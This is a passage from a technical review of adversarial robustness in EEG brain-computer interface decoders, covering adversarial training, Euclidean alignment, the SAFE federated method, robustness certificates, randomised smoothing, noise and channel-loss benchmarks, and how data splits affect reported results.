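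Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because some features are informative but weak. Suppose a two-class decoder uses 601 features, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One feature shifts by +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other 600 shift by only +0.08 or −0.08. A linear decoder that weights each feature by its shift is right 98.6% of the time, mostly because of the weak features. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can reverse all 600 weak shifts, which lowers accuracy to 48.9%. A decoder that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy of 84.1% and an attacked accuracy of 81.6%. Adversarial training at this budget favours the second decoder, which is 14.5 points less accurate on clean trials.

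With real EEG, the loss of clean accuracy may be smaller, or accuracy may even rise. In a small dataset, many weak features appear in the training recordings by chance and disappear in the next session. A decoder that ignores them loses no accuracy on new recordings and may gain some.

### The early studies

*Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared five forms of adversarial training on three EEG datasets, with three networks and three white-box attacks. The plain form was promising, but extra penalty terms borrowed from image research did not work well on EEG. Such a penalty typically grows with the difference between the decoder's outputs for a clean trial and its perturbed copy, and the penalty's weight sets how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for attacked accuracy.

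A year later, *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) compared defence strategies. *PAT* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies for the finding that defences often make EEG decoders less accurate on clean trials, which is the problem alignment was meant to solve.

### Euclidean alignment

He and Wu proposed Euclidean alignment in 2020 to make recordings from different people and sessions more alike. Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explains the procedure. For N trials X₁ to X_N from one person or session, it first averages their covariance matrices:

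R̄ = (1/N) · Σ Xₙ Xₙᵀ

It then multiplies every trial by the inverse square root of that average:

X̃ₙ = R̄^(−1/2) Xₙ

The average covariance of the aligned trials is R̄^(−1/2) R̄ R̄^(−1/2) = I, the identity matrix. Every person's channels therefore all have the same average power and are, on average, uncorrelated with each other. Alignment needs no labels, and Wu recommends applying it after band-pass filtering and before the decoder.

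An example with a single channel shows why alignment helps. Suppose left-hand trials have a power of 1 in one session and right-hand trials have a power of 2. In the next session the amplitudes are twice as large, so the powers are 4 and 8. No single threshold separates left from right in both sessions, because right-hand trials in the first session have less power than left-hand trials in the second. Alignment divides each power by its session average, 1.5 or 6, which gives 0.67 for left and 1.33 for right in both sessions, so a threshold of 1 separates them in both.

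Wu tested the alignment method on left-hand and right-hand imagery from five people. With a classical decoder, alignment improved average accuracy whether it came before or after spatial filtering, and the best pipeline reached 81.6% without any labelled trials from the new person. The evidence for EEGNet is weaker because Wu tested it on raw trials, aligned raw trials, and trials that were both filtered and aligned, but not on trials that were only filtered. EEGNet did much better than chance only on the filtered and aligned trials, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from alignment. Riemannian alignment, an older, related method, raised EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery by 1.7 to 4.5 points in the studies that Wu lists.

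### Does adversarial training raise both accuracies?

Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) introduced alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), which aligns the trials before adversarial training. They tested it with EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on five datasets of motor imagery and event-related potentials (responses to an event, such as the P300), and concluded that it made decoders both more accurate and more robust. Chen, Jia and Wu (2025) later benchmarked alignment-based defences in *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs*.

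The conclusion about ABAT is easy to misread because ABAT combines alignment with adversarial training. Together they can raise clean accuracy even if adversarial training lowers it, as long as alignment raises it by more. Alignment can also raise attacked accuracy, and it added 18 points under PGD for Chen, Wang and Wu's ordinarily trained EEGNet. Separating the two effects requires comparing four decoders: one with neither component, one with only alignment, one with only adversarial training, and one with both.

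*SAFE*, the 2026 paper by Jia and colleagues, provides half of that comparison on five datasets. They aligned the data for every method, so the difference between their ordinary and adversarially trained decoders comes from adversarial training alone. They trained EEGNet on the pooled trials of everyone but one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this with five random seeds. For adversarial training, they used FGSM perturbations of 0.03 standard deviations. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean trials, in per cent.

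| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, 6 classes, 10 people | 38.85 | 29.27 | −9.58 |
| Motor imagery, 4 classes, 9 people | 50.84 | 51.15 | +0.31 |
| Motor imagery, 2 classes, 14 people | 77.46 | 74.90 | −2.56 |
| Event-related potentials, 10 people | 80.77 | 79.19 | −1.58 |
| Event-related potentials, 8 people with ALS | 70.84 | 69.55 | −1.29 |

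Even with alignment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, and cut it by a quarter on the six-class task. Average clean accuracy rose slightly on the four-class dataset, but results varied widely between people. Five of the nine lost up to 7.0 points, and the other four gained up to 9.4.

This does not refute Chen, Wang and Wu. On the four-class dataset they trained on one session and tested on another, which is easier than decoding a new person's EEG. Jia and colleagues also tried only one training budget in this comparison, and a smaller one might have reduced clean accuracy less on the six-class task. But their results show that aligning the data first doesn't always prevent adversarial training from lowering clean accuracy.

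### What each part of SAFE contributes

SAFE is a method for federated learning, in which each person's recordings stay on their own device. The devices train local copies of the decoder and send only parameters to a server, which averages them. SAFE adds three components to this scheme:

- Batch-specific normalisation uses each batch's own mean and standard deviation, in training as well as testing.
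- Adversarial training uses FGSM, to spare devices with little computing power.
- Adversarial weight perturbation briefly moves the network's weights in a harmful direction, by 1% of their size, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The aim is a decoder whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

Jia and colleagues tested the components on two datasets by switching them on and off. The white-box columns average results from FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. All figures are balanced accuracies, and chance is 16.7% for the six-class task and 50% for event-related potentials.

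| Components | Six-class imagery, clean | Six-class imagery, white-box | Event-related potentials, clean | Event-related potentials, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 10.3% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| Normalisation | 42.3% | 12.9% | 81.2% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial training | 26.1% | 20.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 40.7% | 25.0% | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Normalisation and weight perturbation | 41.9% | 15.6% | 81.7% | 71.5% |
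| All three | 41.9% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 75.1% |

The full method raises clean accuracy on the six-class task by about 6 points and white-box accuracy by more than 17 compared with plain federated training. Most of the clean gain comes from normalisation. Adding the other two components to a decoder that already has normalisation raises accuracy under attack by about 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4. This is still an excellent trade-off, but it doesn't show that the defence makes the decoder more accurate on clean trials.

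The components also interact. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on the six-class task by 9.4 points without normalisation but only 1.6 points with it, and the gain under attack is slightly larger with normalisation. One plausible reason is that normalisation removes differences between people, so the decoder no longer needs the weak features that adversarial training discards. Alignment is also meant to remove these differences, and every decoder in the table had aligned data, so the results suggest that alignment left much of the difference in place.

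Jia and colleagues' figures support a significant drop in clean accuracy only for adversarial training alone on the six-class task, although they report one for both adversarial training alone and weight perturbation alone. Weight perturbation alone left clean accuracy on that task at 35.6%. On event-related potentials, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points, and weight perturbation alone raised it to 80.2%.

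They also describe the defended methods' losses under white-box attack as minor. On average, the full method loses 6.5 points on event-related potentials but 14 points on six-class imagery, which is a third of its clean accuracy on that task.

### Attacking through the alignment

Adversarial training changes only the decoder's parameters, so a standard white-box attack is a reasonable test of it. Alignment and batch normalisation add processing steps that an adaptive attack has to take into account.

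Chen, Wang and Wu perturbed trials that were already aligned. Jia and colleagues also define their attacks on the decoder's input, and they don't describe recomputing the alignment from attacked trials or taking a gradient through it. A test that starts from the recording has two versions, depending on when the attack begins.

If the attack begins after R̄ has been computed from clean trials, R̄ is a fixed matrix. Let g be the gradient with respect to the aligned trial. The gradient with respect to the recorded trial is then

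R̄^(−1/2) g

Including the alignment in the attack therefore takes one extra matrix multiplication. This can change the result considerably, because alignment amplifies small differences between similar channels. In the earlier example of two channels with a correlation of 0.98, the scaled difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2 has a variance of 0.02 if each channel has a standard deviation of 1. Raising one channel and lowering the other by 0.05 changes that difference by 50% of its standard deviation, compared with 7% when the same nominal budget is applied after alignment. The stronger attack does more damage only if the decoder relies on such differences, which has to be tested.

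If the attack runs through the whole session, the decoder computes R̄ from attacked trials, and the alignment partly adapts to the attack. In the two-channel example, if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the EEG, it raises the variance of the difference from 0.02 to 0.025. The change then falls from 0.50 to 0.45 standard deviations, so the adaptation gives little protection.

Recomputing the alignment helps much more against the filtering attack of 2024, which multiplies every trial by the same matrix W. If W is invertible, the new average covariance is W R̄ Wᵀ, and the aligned trial becomes

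(W R̄ Wᵀ)^(−1/2) W Xₙ = Q X̃ₙ, where QQᵀ = I

Since Q is orthogonal, it can rotate or reflect the aligned channels but can't stretch them. If W only changes the overall gain, Q is the identity and the attack has no effect. If R̄ is fixed, the full effect of W remains. The same decoder could therefore appear vulnerable or fairly resistant to this attack depending on whether R̄ is fixed, which papers seldom report.

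Re-referencing complicates the choice of injection point. Wu got the best results by subtracting the average of all channels before alignment. The channels then sum to zero, so one direction in the data has no power and R̄ has no ordinary inverse. Software has to drop that direction or add a small constant to its power. If it adds the constant, an attack inserted between re-referencing and alignment could exploit a very large amplification that no electrode signal could reach. Adding the perturbation before re-referencing avoids this.

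Batch normalisation raises similar questions. Jia and colleagues always tested in batches of eight, so with batch normalisation each trial's predicted label depended on the other seven. Perturbing all eight together could have a different success rate from perturbing one and leaving the rest clean. The paper doesn't specify whether the attack accounts for this dependence, or how many steps PGD took. Three of its five datasets have only two classes, for which one of AutoAttack's losses is undefined, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced that loss. The white-box results are strong evidence that adversarial training helps, since accuracy rises so much under the same attacks, but the exact accuracies under attack are less certain.

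Because SAFE normalises trials in batches of eight, a speller using it would have to wait for eight trials or normalise each new trial with the ones before it. SAFE needs no labelled data from a new user, but its alignment and normalisation both need that person's unlabelled trials.

### A defence built on architecture

Chowdhury and Hossain attribute robustness to their network's design rather than to a training method. Either training on FGSM perturbations or their use of an ensemble could explain why the network scored higher under attack than on clean data.

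The defence split the data into ten parts, trained ten networks that each left out a different part, and averaged their outputs. Nine of the ten networks had therefore trained on any given trial in that data. If the perturbed test trials came from the same data, the ensemble may largely have memorised them. An attack computed on one network is only a transfer attack on the other nine, whereas an adaptive attack would use the gradient of the averaged output. The paper does not specify which gradient the attack used, and it reports no adaptive attack.

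Chowdhury and Hossain also credit the network's small size for its robustness. Their images are 224 by 224 pixels, and if each of the two pooling layers halves the width and height, the final layer alone has about 400,000 weights, far more than all of EEGNet. The paper has no experiment that varies only the network's size, so it provides little evidence that small size is a defence.

### Comparing defences fairly

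A single average of clean and attacked accuracy doesn't show how much of one was traded for the other. Chen, Jia and colleagues report that *PAT*, which combines alignment, data augmentation, adversarial training and knowledge from other users, beat leading transfer methods by 9.76% in "average accuracy and robustness". A gain of about ten points in that average could mean ten points on each measure, or a loss of five on clean trials and a gain of 25 under attack. Jia and colleagues average clean, white-box and black-box accuracy. On the six-class task, plain federated training and adversarial training alone both average 24.0%, although their clean accuracies are 35.5% and 26.1%.

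The share of clean accuracy that survives an attack can mislead as well. On the six-class task, adversarial training alone keeps 78% of its clean accuracy, while the full SAFE method keeps 66%. But the full method is more accurate both on clean trials and under attack, so these results give no reason to prefer adversarial training alone.

A plot can show each decoder as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and attacked accuracy on the vertical axis. A decoder is dominated if another is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. On each task, only two or three of the six decoders in the table are not dominated, and the full method is always among them.

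The plot should also include a decoder that always predicts the same class. No attack can change its predictions, so its balanced accuracy stays at chance, which is 16.7% on the six-class task. This is higher than the attacked accuracy of every decoder in the table without adversarial training.

The constant decoder is also a useful baseline when clean accuracies differ. A system that used the full SAFE decoder on a random 37.5% of trials and gave a fixed answer on the rest would have a clean accuracy of 26.1%, the same as adversarial training alone. Its white-box accuracy would be 20.8%, slightly above the 20.3% of adversarial training alone. Adversarial training alone is therefore no more robust than a better decoder whose output is replaced by a fixed answer on most trials.

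The clearest estimates of what adversarial training contributes in this study come from comparing normalisation with weight perturbation to the full method, since the two differ only in adversarial training. On the six-class task, both have a clean accuracy of 41.9%, which makes them easier to compare. Under white-box attack, accuracy is 15.6% without adversarial training and 27.8% with it, so it adds about 12 points without reducing clean accuracy. The same comparison on event-related potentials gives a gain of 3.6 points.

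Such pairs rarely occur by chance, but a developer can create them by varying the strength of each defence. For adversarial training, this means repeating the training at several budgets, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Testing every decoder at the same set of attack budgets then gives a plot of attacked accuracy against clean accuracy for each attack budget, with one curve per defence. At a given clean accuracy, the defence with the higher curve is better. The decoders must also share the same alignment, network, data split and point of attack, since changing any of these can shift a curve more than the defence does.

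Wu co-authored the 2023 benchmark, ABAT, its 2025 successor, *PAT* and *SAFE*, and helped develop Euclidean alignment. The most useful next test of these defences would be a comparison by another group that applied the attack to the recording before alignment.

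## Robustness certificates and tests with ordinary noise

Attacks give only an upper limit on the accuracy a decoder can guarantee. A robustness certificate supplies a lower limit. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label of a particular trial. Certified accuracy is the share of test trials that the decoder labels correctly and that have such a proof. If A* is again the accuracy that would remain under the most harmful permitted perturbations, then

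certified accuracy ≤ A* ≤ attacked accuracy

When the certificate gives a lower limit of 50% on accuracy under attack and the attack gives an upper limit of 54%, a tester knows almost exactly how robust the decoder is. If the lower limit is 0%, the certificate adds nothing to the attack result.

Some studies also test decoders with ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise or a lost electrode, which are not optimised to cause errors. These tests are closer to daily use, but they don't measure adversarial robustness.

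### From a bounded output to a guaranteed label

Let F(x) be the vector of logits that a decoder computes for trial x. The decoder has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two trials,

‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

L is thus the most that the decoder can amplify a difference between inputs. For a perturbation δ with a Euclidean norm of at most ε, it follows that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ Lε

This limits how far the output moves, but it doesn't yet protect the label, because a tiny movement is enough when two logits are almost equal. The label depends on the margin M, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The most harmful movement lowers the first and raises the second equally. If the output moves a distance d in that direction, each logit changes by d/√2 and the margin shrinks by √2·d. Since d is at most Lε, the label can't change if

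M > √2 · L · ε

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives this condition and the certified radius that follows from it, M/(√2·L). For a decoder with L = 10, a trial with a margin of M = 3 has a certified radius of 0.21. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 can disable a gradient attack, but it multiplies M and L by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change.

Finding the exact L of a network usually takes too much computation, so testers multiply upper bounds for its layers. If one layer amplifies differences at most threefold and the next at most fourfold, the pair amplifies them at most twelvefold. The true figure is often much lower, because the two layers rarely amplify the same difference most. In an ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this product was about 40 times too large. With two smaller sources of slack,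 the certified radius was about 1/80 of the smallest perturbation an attack found.

Their remedy is to add √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class during training, so the network achieves a low loss only if the correct class's logit exceeds every other by a margin that certifies radius c. If c is too large, a network that gives every trial the same output has the lowest loss.

A certificate applies only to perturbations added at the processing stage for which it was computed. Fixed Euclidean alignment acts as an extra layer before the decoder. If two channels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, alignment amplifies the difference between them about sevenfold, so a radius certified for the aligned trial could be about seven times smaller for the recording.

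### Bindra's certificates

Bindra's *When Certificates Fail*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, applies these bounds to EEG. It uses BCI Competition IV 2a, the motor imagery dataset from the 2019 test. The table gives mean accuracy under PGD, calculated from the clean accuracies and the reported losses.

| ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
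| 0.10 | 48.5% | 45.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 6.8% | 18.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

At ε = 0.25, FBCSP+LDA lost 24.4 points, slightly less than EEGNet. As a control, Bindra trained decoders on shuffled labels, which lowered clean accuracy to 21.8%, close to chance. The decoders trained on the correct labels had therefore learned information relevant to the task.

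Bindra ran two checks based on L. The first tested whether the output moved by no more than Lε, and it passed at every budget. The second counted the trials whose margin exceeded about √2·L·ε, and there were none at any budget above zero. In the abstract, Bindra emphasises the first result and reports that the certificate stays valid for all nine people while EEGNet's accuracy collapses.

That framing is misleading. If L is a valid upper bound, every network passes the first check, however fragile it is, so passing shows only that the calculation was correct. Only the margin condition guarantees that a label won't change. Overestimating L makes the first check easier to pass and the margin condition harder to meet. No trial met the margin condition, so no guarantee failed. Bindra concedes much of this in the text, calling the finding "a gap, not a contradiction" and attributing part of it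 to the loose bound.

The product-of-layers bound was far too loose for these decoders. At ε = 0.05, the margin condition requires the margin M to exceed 0.071·L. If the most confident correct trial had a margin of 5, L must have been at least 70. EEGNet's worst-case accuracy at that budget could be anywhere from 0% to 53.7%, and the upper figure comes from the attack alone.

Bindra proposes tighter local estimates of L, which describe the decoder only near a given trial. These would also have to be upper bounds, and the steepest slope found by sampling may not be one, because the decoder may be steeper between the samples.

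Bindra calls the gap "architecture-independent", but this applies only to the loss of accuracy, because the classical decoders had no certificate. In fact, CSP+LDA has no finite L. Its features are logarithms of power, which fall without limit as the filtered signal approaches zero. A bound for each trial is easier. If the filtered trial wᵀx has Euclidean length s, a perturbation of size ε changes s by at most ‖w‖ε, so as long as s is larger than that, the feature stays between

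2 log(s − ‖w‖ε) and 2 log(s + ‖w‖ε)

LDA adds up the features with fixed weights, so these ranges also limit how far its scores can move. This certificate would take little computation and avoids multiplying bounds over many layers.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which does not require L, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a trial, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this procedure, and it holds for a base decoder of any architecture.

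Suppose a trial lies at distance m from a flat decision boundary. Noise with standard deviation σ in every entry leaves the trial on its own side with probability p = Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of unchanged labels therefore reveals the distance: m = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For boundaries of any shape, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives the certified radius as

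R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels under noise. With two classes this reduces to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

A tester can only estimate p_A. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes a procedure that uses a first batch of noisy copies to select the label and a second to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A. If that limit is one half or less, the decoder abstains. Because p_A is estimated, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) uses the term "approximate" certified accuracy for the share of trials that the procedure labels correctly, without abstaining, and certifies at the required radius.

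The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If only 100 copies are used and all receive the same label, the radius is 1.50σ. In *Accelerated Smoothing*'s tests, certified accuracy with 100 copies fell quickly to zero as the radius grew.

Nobody seems to have applied randomised smoothing to EEG decoders yet. The closest work is *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024), which applies it to time series in general. The paper builds on the idea of combining several classifiers, which makes predictions vary less under noise and so raises the lower bound on p_A.

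Certification is harder for long EEG trials because small changes to each entry add up. A change of 0.05 in every entry of a 22 by 1,000 trial has a Euclidean norm of 7.4. Certifying that radius with 1,000 copies would require a σ of at least 3, which means noise with nine times the power of the signal. Smaller Euclidean budgets look more realistic. A radius of 0.25 needs a σ of only about 0.10, and Bindra's EEGNet lost 2.7 points under Gaussian noise of severity 0.10. If severity is the standard deviation of the noise, smoothing might certify some trials at a budget where the margin condition certified none. The guarantee would apply to the voting decoder, not to the original EEGNet, and every decision would take 1,000 classifications.

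### Noise, lost channels and changes of scale

Besides PGD, Bindra tested EEGNet with disturbances that resemble faults occurring in use. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of trials whose label changed. A dash means the paper lists no result for that combination.

| Disturbance | Severity 0.10 | Severity 0.25 | Severity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.7 (16%) | 16.2 (47%) | 30.9 (69%) |
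| Alpha-band noise | – | 13.8 (39%) | 28.2 (62%) |
| High-beta noise | – | 25.5 (59%) | 31.9 (72%) |
| Low-gamma noise | – | 16.2 (45%) | 30.1 (69%) |
| Channel dropout | 15.6 (42%) | 24.5 (60%) | 28.7 (65%) |

Gaussian noise of severity 0.10 changed one in six predicted labels but lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. For a wheelchair user, a command that varies with the noise is a problem even if average accuracy hardly changes.

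Shifts in time did little harm. A shift of 8 samples lowered the score by 0.6 points and one of 32 samples by 1.7. Changes in amplitude did more harm, and reducing it was worse than increasing it. Multiplying the trial by 0.75 lowered the score by 11.3 points, while multiplying it by 1.25 lowered it by 5.7. At 0.5 and 1.5, the losses were 29.6 and 12.3 points.

Bindra applied all of these disturbances after standardisation, which would otherwise have undone the changes of amplitude.

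### Foundation models under disturbance

The 2026 benchmark *Beyond Accuracy* fine-tuned six EEG foundation models on clean data from ten datasets, trained EEGNet on the same data, and added disturbances only at test time. No test subject appeared in the training data. The table gives the mean loss of balanced accuracy in percentage points. It leaves out BIOT, which failed to learn most tasks, and two sleep datasets with too few channels. At −5 dB, the noise has about three times the power of the signal. Pink noise, like EEG, is stronger at low frequencies.

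| Model | White noise, −5 dB | Pink noise, −5 dB | Channels zeroed, p = 0.5 | Channels removed, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 6.3 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| EEGNet | 11.9 | 12.7 | 8.4 | – |
| LaBraM | 12.4 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| CBraMod | 18.1 | 18.3 | 10.8 | – |
| NeuroRVQ | 19.6 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| REVE | 20.1 | 21.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Pre-training on large collections of EEG did not reliably make decoders more robust than EEGNet, which has 3,400 parameters here. BrainOmni's performance fell the least under white noise and the most when channels were set to zero, while REVE showed the reverse pattern. REVE's pre-training drops 10% of the channels, which may have prepared it for missing ones.

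According to the benchmark, BrainOmni may resist noise because it compresses all channels into 16 internal signals and because it was trained on magnetic as well as electrical recordings. Bandwidth may be another reason, since BrainOmni receives frequencies up to 96 Hz and the other models only up to 45 Hz. If the noise was scaled after filtering, BrainOmni's white noise was spread over about twice the range, which made it about 3 dB weaker in the band that all the models share.

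The averages include a seizure detection dataset on which white noise raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy by 9.6 points. That dataset has only 14 patients, and its results vary widely between test groups. Without it, the order of the two models reverses, and EEGNet's mean loss (15.0 points) is larger than LaBraM's (14.0).

Zeroing a channel is a different test from removing it, because a zero is a false measurement. For example, if a decoder subtracts two neighbouring channels to cancel the background they share, zeroing one leaves the whole background of the other. A model that accepts any set of electrodes can leave out a missing channel instead. BrainOmni loses 12.8 points when channels are zeroed but 2.4 when they are left out. Studies of channel loss are therefore comparable only if they handle missing channels in the same way.

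Each channel is lost with probability p, so the share actually lost can differ from p. The benchmark drew one set of channels for each dataset and level of p. For seizures, the sets for p = 0.3 and p = 0.5 happened to contain the same seven of 19 channels, so the test at p = 0.5 was no harder than the one at p = 0.3.

The benchmark also zeroed whole regions of the scalp. Models usually lost more performance when the zeroed region was the one expected to carry the task's signal than when it was a control region. The exception was PhysioNet's four-class motor imagery dataset, where zeroing the control region hurt every model more. The benchmark attributes this to eye movements that contaminate the recordings. Eye movements may also explain why EEGNet lost only 7.6 points on this dataset under white noise at −5 dB, compared with 34.2 on a dataset of executed movements. A decoder that relies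 on large eye signals can withstand a lot of noise even if it is not good at reading imagined movement.

In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on fewer electrodes than they were trained with. With the same REVE encoder, averaging the output within ten regions of the scalp kept predictions fairly stable, while using REVE's learned global summary produced some of the largest losses in the study. Robustness to missing electrodes therefore depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

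### Channels in the wrong order

EEG channels can end up in the wrong rows of the data matrix, for example when someone swaps two plugs. Wang and Li (2026), in *What Robustness Evaluation Is Needed Toward Practical Usage of EEG Decoding Models?*, tested decoders on BCI Competition IV 2a with misplaced channels and with missing channels set to zero. They pooled all people and sessions before splitting the trials at random, so the decoders were not tested on new users.

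| Decoder | All channels | 10% zeroed | 30% zeroed | 50% zeroed | One shuffle for all trials | New shuffle for each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCNN | 61.4% | 45.5% | 33.9% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| EEGConformer | 60.5% | 42.8% | 31.6% | 29.0% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| EEGNet | 59.1% | 42.1% | 32.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| ShallowCNN | 60.0% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 27.7% |

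Losing about two of the 22 electrodes reduced performance by 16 to 18 points. Bindra reports similar drops for EEGNet on the same dataset, with 15.6 points at severity 0.10 (17.0 here) and 28.7 at 0.50 (29.6 here). The finding is more convincing because the two studies agree despite using different data splits.

Wang and Li conclude that decoders cope reasonably well with missing channels and are much more sensitive to channel order, but their numbers support this only weakly. With half the channels missing, the decoders were only 4 to 6 points above the 25% chance level and 1 to 3 points better than with shuffled channels. The comparison is also uneven, because a random shuffle of 22 channels leaves only one in its proper place on average, which is a far larger fault than losing two. Swapping one pair of channels would be a fairer comparison and is more likely to happen by accident.

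### Average case and worst case

Noise tests measure how often a decoder fails under typical disturbances, while attacks search for the most harmful one. For example, if a trial lies 0.2 from a flat decision boundary, an attacker can change its label with a Euclidean perturbation just over 0.2. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the trial's 22,000 entries has a norm of about 15, or 74 times as much. Yet it changes the label only 2.3% of the time, because almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary.

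Resistance to ordinary noise therefore doesn't imply resistance to attack. Even the ranking of models under noise may differ between tests. LaBraM's performance fell less than CBraMod's in *Beyond Accuracy*, but far more in Cong and colleagues' emotion recognition test, which used much weaker Gaussian noise.

A robustness certificate covers ordinary noise only when the noise is small enough. A certified radius of 0.25 covers every disturbance with a Euclidean norm below 0.25, but setting one channel of 1,000 standardised samples to zero creates a disturbance with a norm of about 32.

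The same problem affects comparisons between severities. Bindra notes that several ordinary disturbances reduce accuracy about as much as PGD at ε = 0.25. If the PGD budget is Euclidean, as seems likely, Gaussian noise of severity 0.50 has a norm about 300 times as large, so similar drops in accuracy don't mean the two are equally dangerous.

Severities of ordinary disturbances also need a common scale, such as the signal-to-perturbation ratio. At severity 0.25, the loss is 24.5 points with missing channels and 16.2 points with Gaussian noise. If severity means the share of channels lost in the first case and the standard deviation of the noise in the second, the ratios would be 6 dB and 12 dB. Noise would reach 6 dB at severity 0.50, where the loss is 30.9 points, so noise would be more damaging than missing channels at the same ratio.

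Different types of disturbance can reduce accuracy by different amounts even at the same ratio. Multiplying a trial by 0.5 or by 1.5 changes every amplitude by half its value, so both have a ratio of 6 dB, but multiplying by 0.5 reduced EEGNet's accuracy by more than twice as much as multiplying by 1.5.

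## Data splits, uncertainty and what a study should report

Every attack result is measured against clean accuracy, which depends on how a study divides its recordings into training and test data. The table shows EEGNet's clean accuracy on BCI Competition IV 2a, a four-class motor imagery dataset, when the test trials came from the same shuffled sessions as the training trials, from another session, or from a new person.

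| Split | Study | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, within subject | Zhang and Wu | 67.1% |
| Across sessions | Chen and colleagues | 60.8% |
| Across sessions | Bindra | 59.4% |
| Across subjects, with alignment | Jia and colleagues | 50.8% |
| Across subjects, without alignment | Zhang and Wu | 45.0% |

Preprocessing and training also differ, so the split doesn't explain the whole difference, but the order is as expected. Electrode contact, drowsiness and slow drift change little from one trial to the next. In an 80/20 shuffle, about 96% of test trials have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the decoder has been trained on nearly the same recording conditions. P300 trials can also overlap. If flashes come every 400 ms and each trial lasts one second, consecutive trials share 600 ms of recording.

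The problem grows when a study cuts long recordings into short windows. The emotion dataset in *SW-ProxyCE* has 10,182 one-second windows per person, but they come from only 45 film viewings, and all the windows from one viewing have the same label. The paper reports a 90/10 within-subject split but doesn't specify whether it kept all the windows from a film together. If it shuffled windows before splitting, a decoder could have scored well by recognising the film. The fully fine-tuned CBraMod decoder had a balanced accuracy of 87.0% within subject and 52.7% on new people. Part of that gap arises because EEG is easier to decode when the training data include the same person, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

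### How the split changes the attack figures

The 2019 test used two splits with the same networks, attack and budget. The table shows clean accuracy on motor imagery and how many percentage points it fell under the white-box attack.

| Network | Clean, within subject | Lost | Clean, across subjects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 67.1% | 51.4 | 45.0% | 21.3 |
| DeepCNN | 53.2% | 27.3 | 47.0% | 21.5 |
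| ShallowCNN | 75.2% | 58.1 | 47.3% | 21.2 |

Within subject, ShallowCNN lost more than twice as much accuracy as DeepCNN. Across subjects, all three networks lost nearly the same amount, starting near 46% and ending near 25%. A reader who saw only the shuffled results would conclude that DeepCNN is by far the most robust, although it lost less mostly because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

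A split can affect measured robustness even when clean accuracy barely changes. In *SW-ProxyCE*, the fully fine-tuned LaBraM decoder for motor imagery had a clean accuracy of 49.8% within subject and 52.3% across subjects. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 4.6% within subject and 37.0% across subjects. The within-subject attacker had labelled reference trials from the person under attack. The within-subject decoder was also fine-tuned on roughly 440 trials instead of about 4,500, which may have left it closer to the public encoder.

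For seizure detection, the difference is reversed. The attack overturned 28.6% of the LaBraM decoder's correct decisions on new people and 5.9% within subject. Because the difference can go in either direction, no general correction can convert a within-subject figure into a cross-subject one.

Preprocessing can also use test data. Chen and colleagues measured robustness only offline, computing the alignment matrix from the whole test session, including trials recorded after the one being labelled. They also tested an alignment that updates trial by trial, as a working BCI would need, but only for clean accuracy. A description of the split is incomplete unless it covers the data used for alignment and normalisation.

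### Why people count for more than trials

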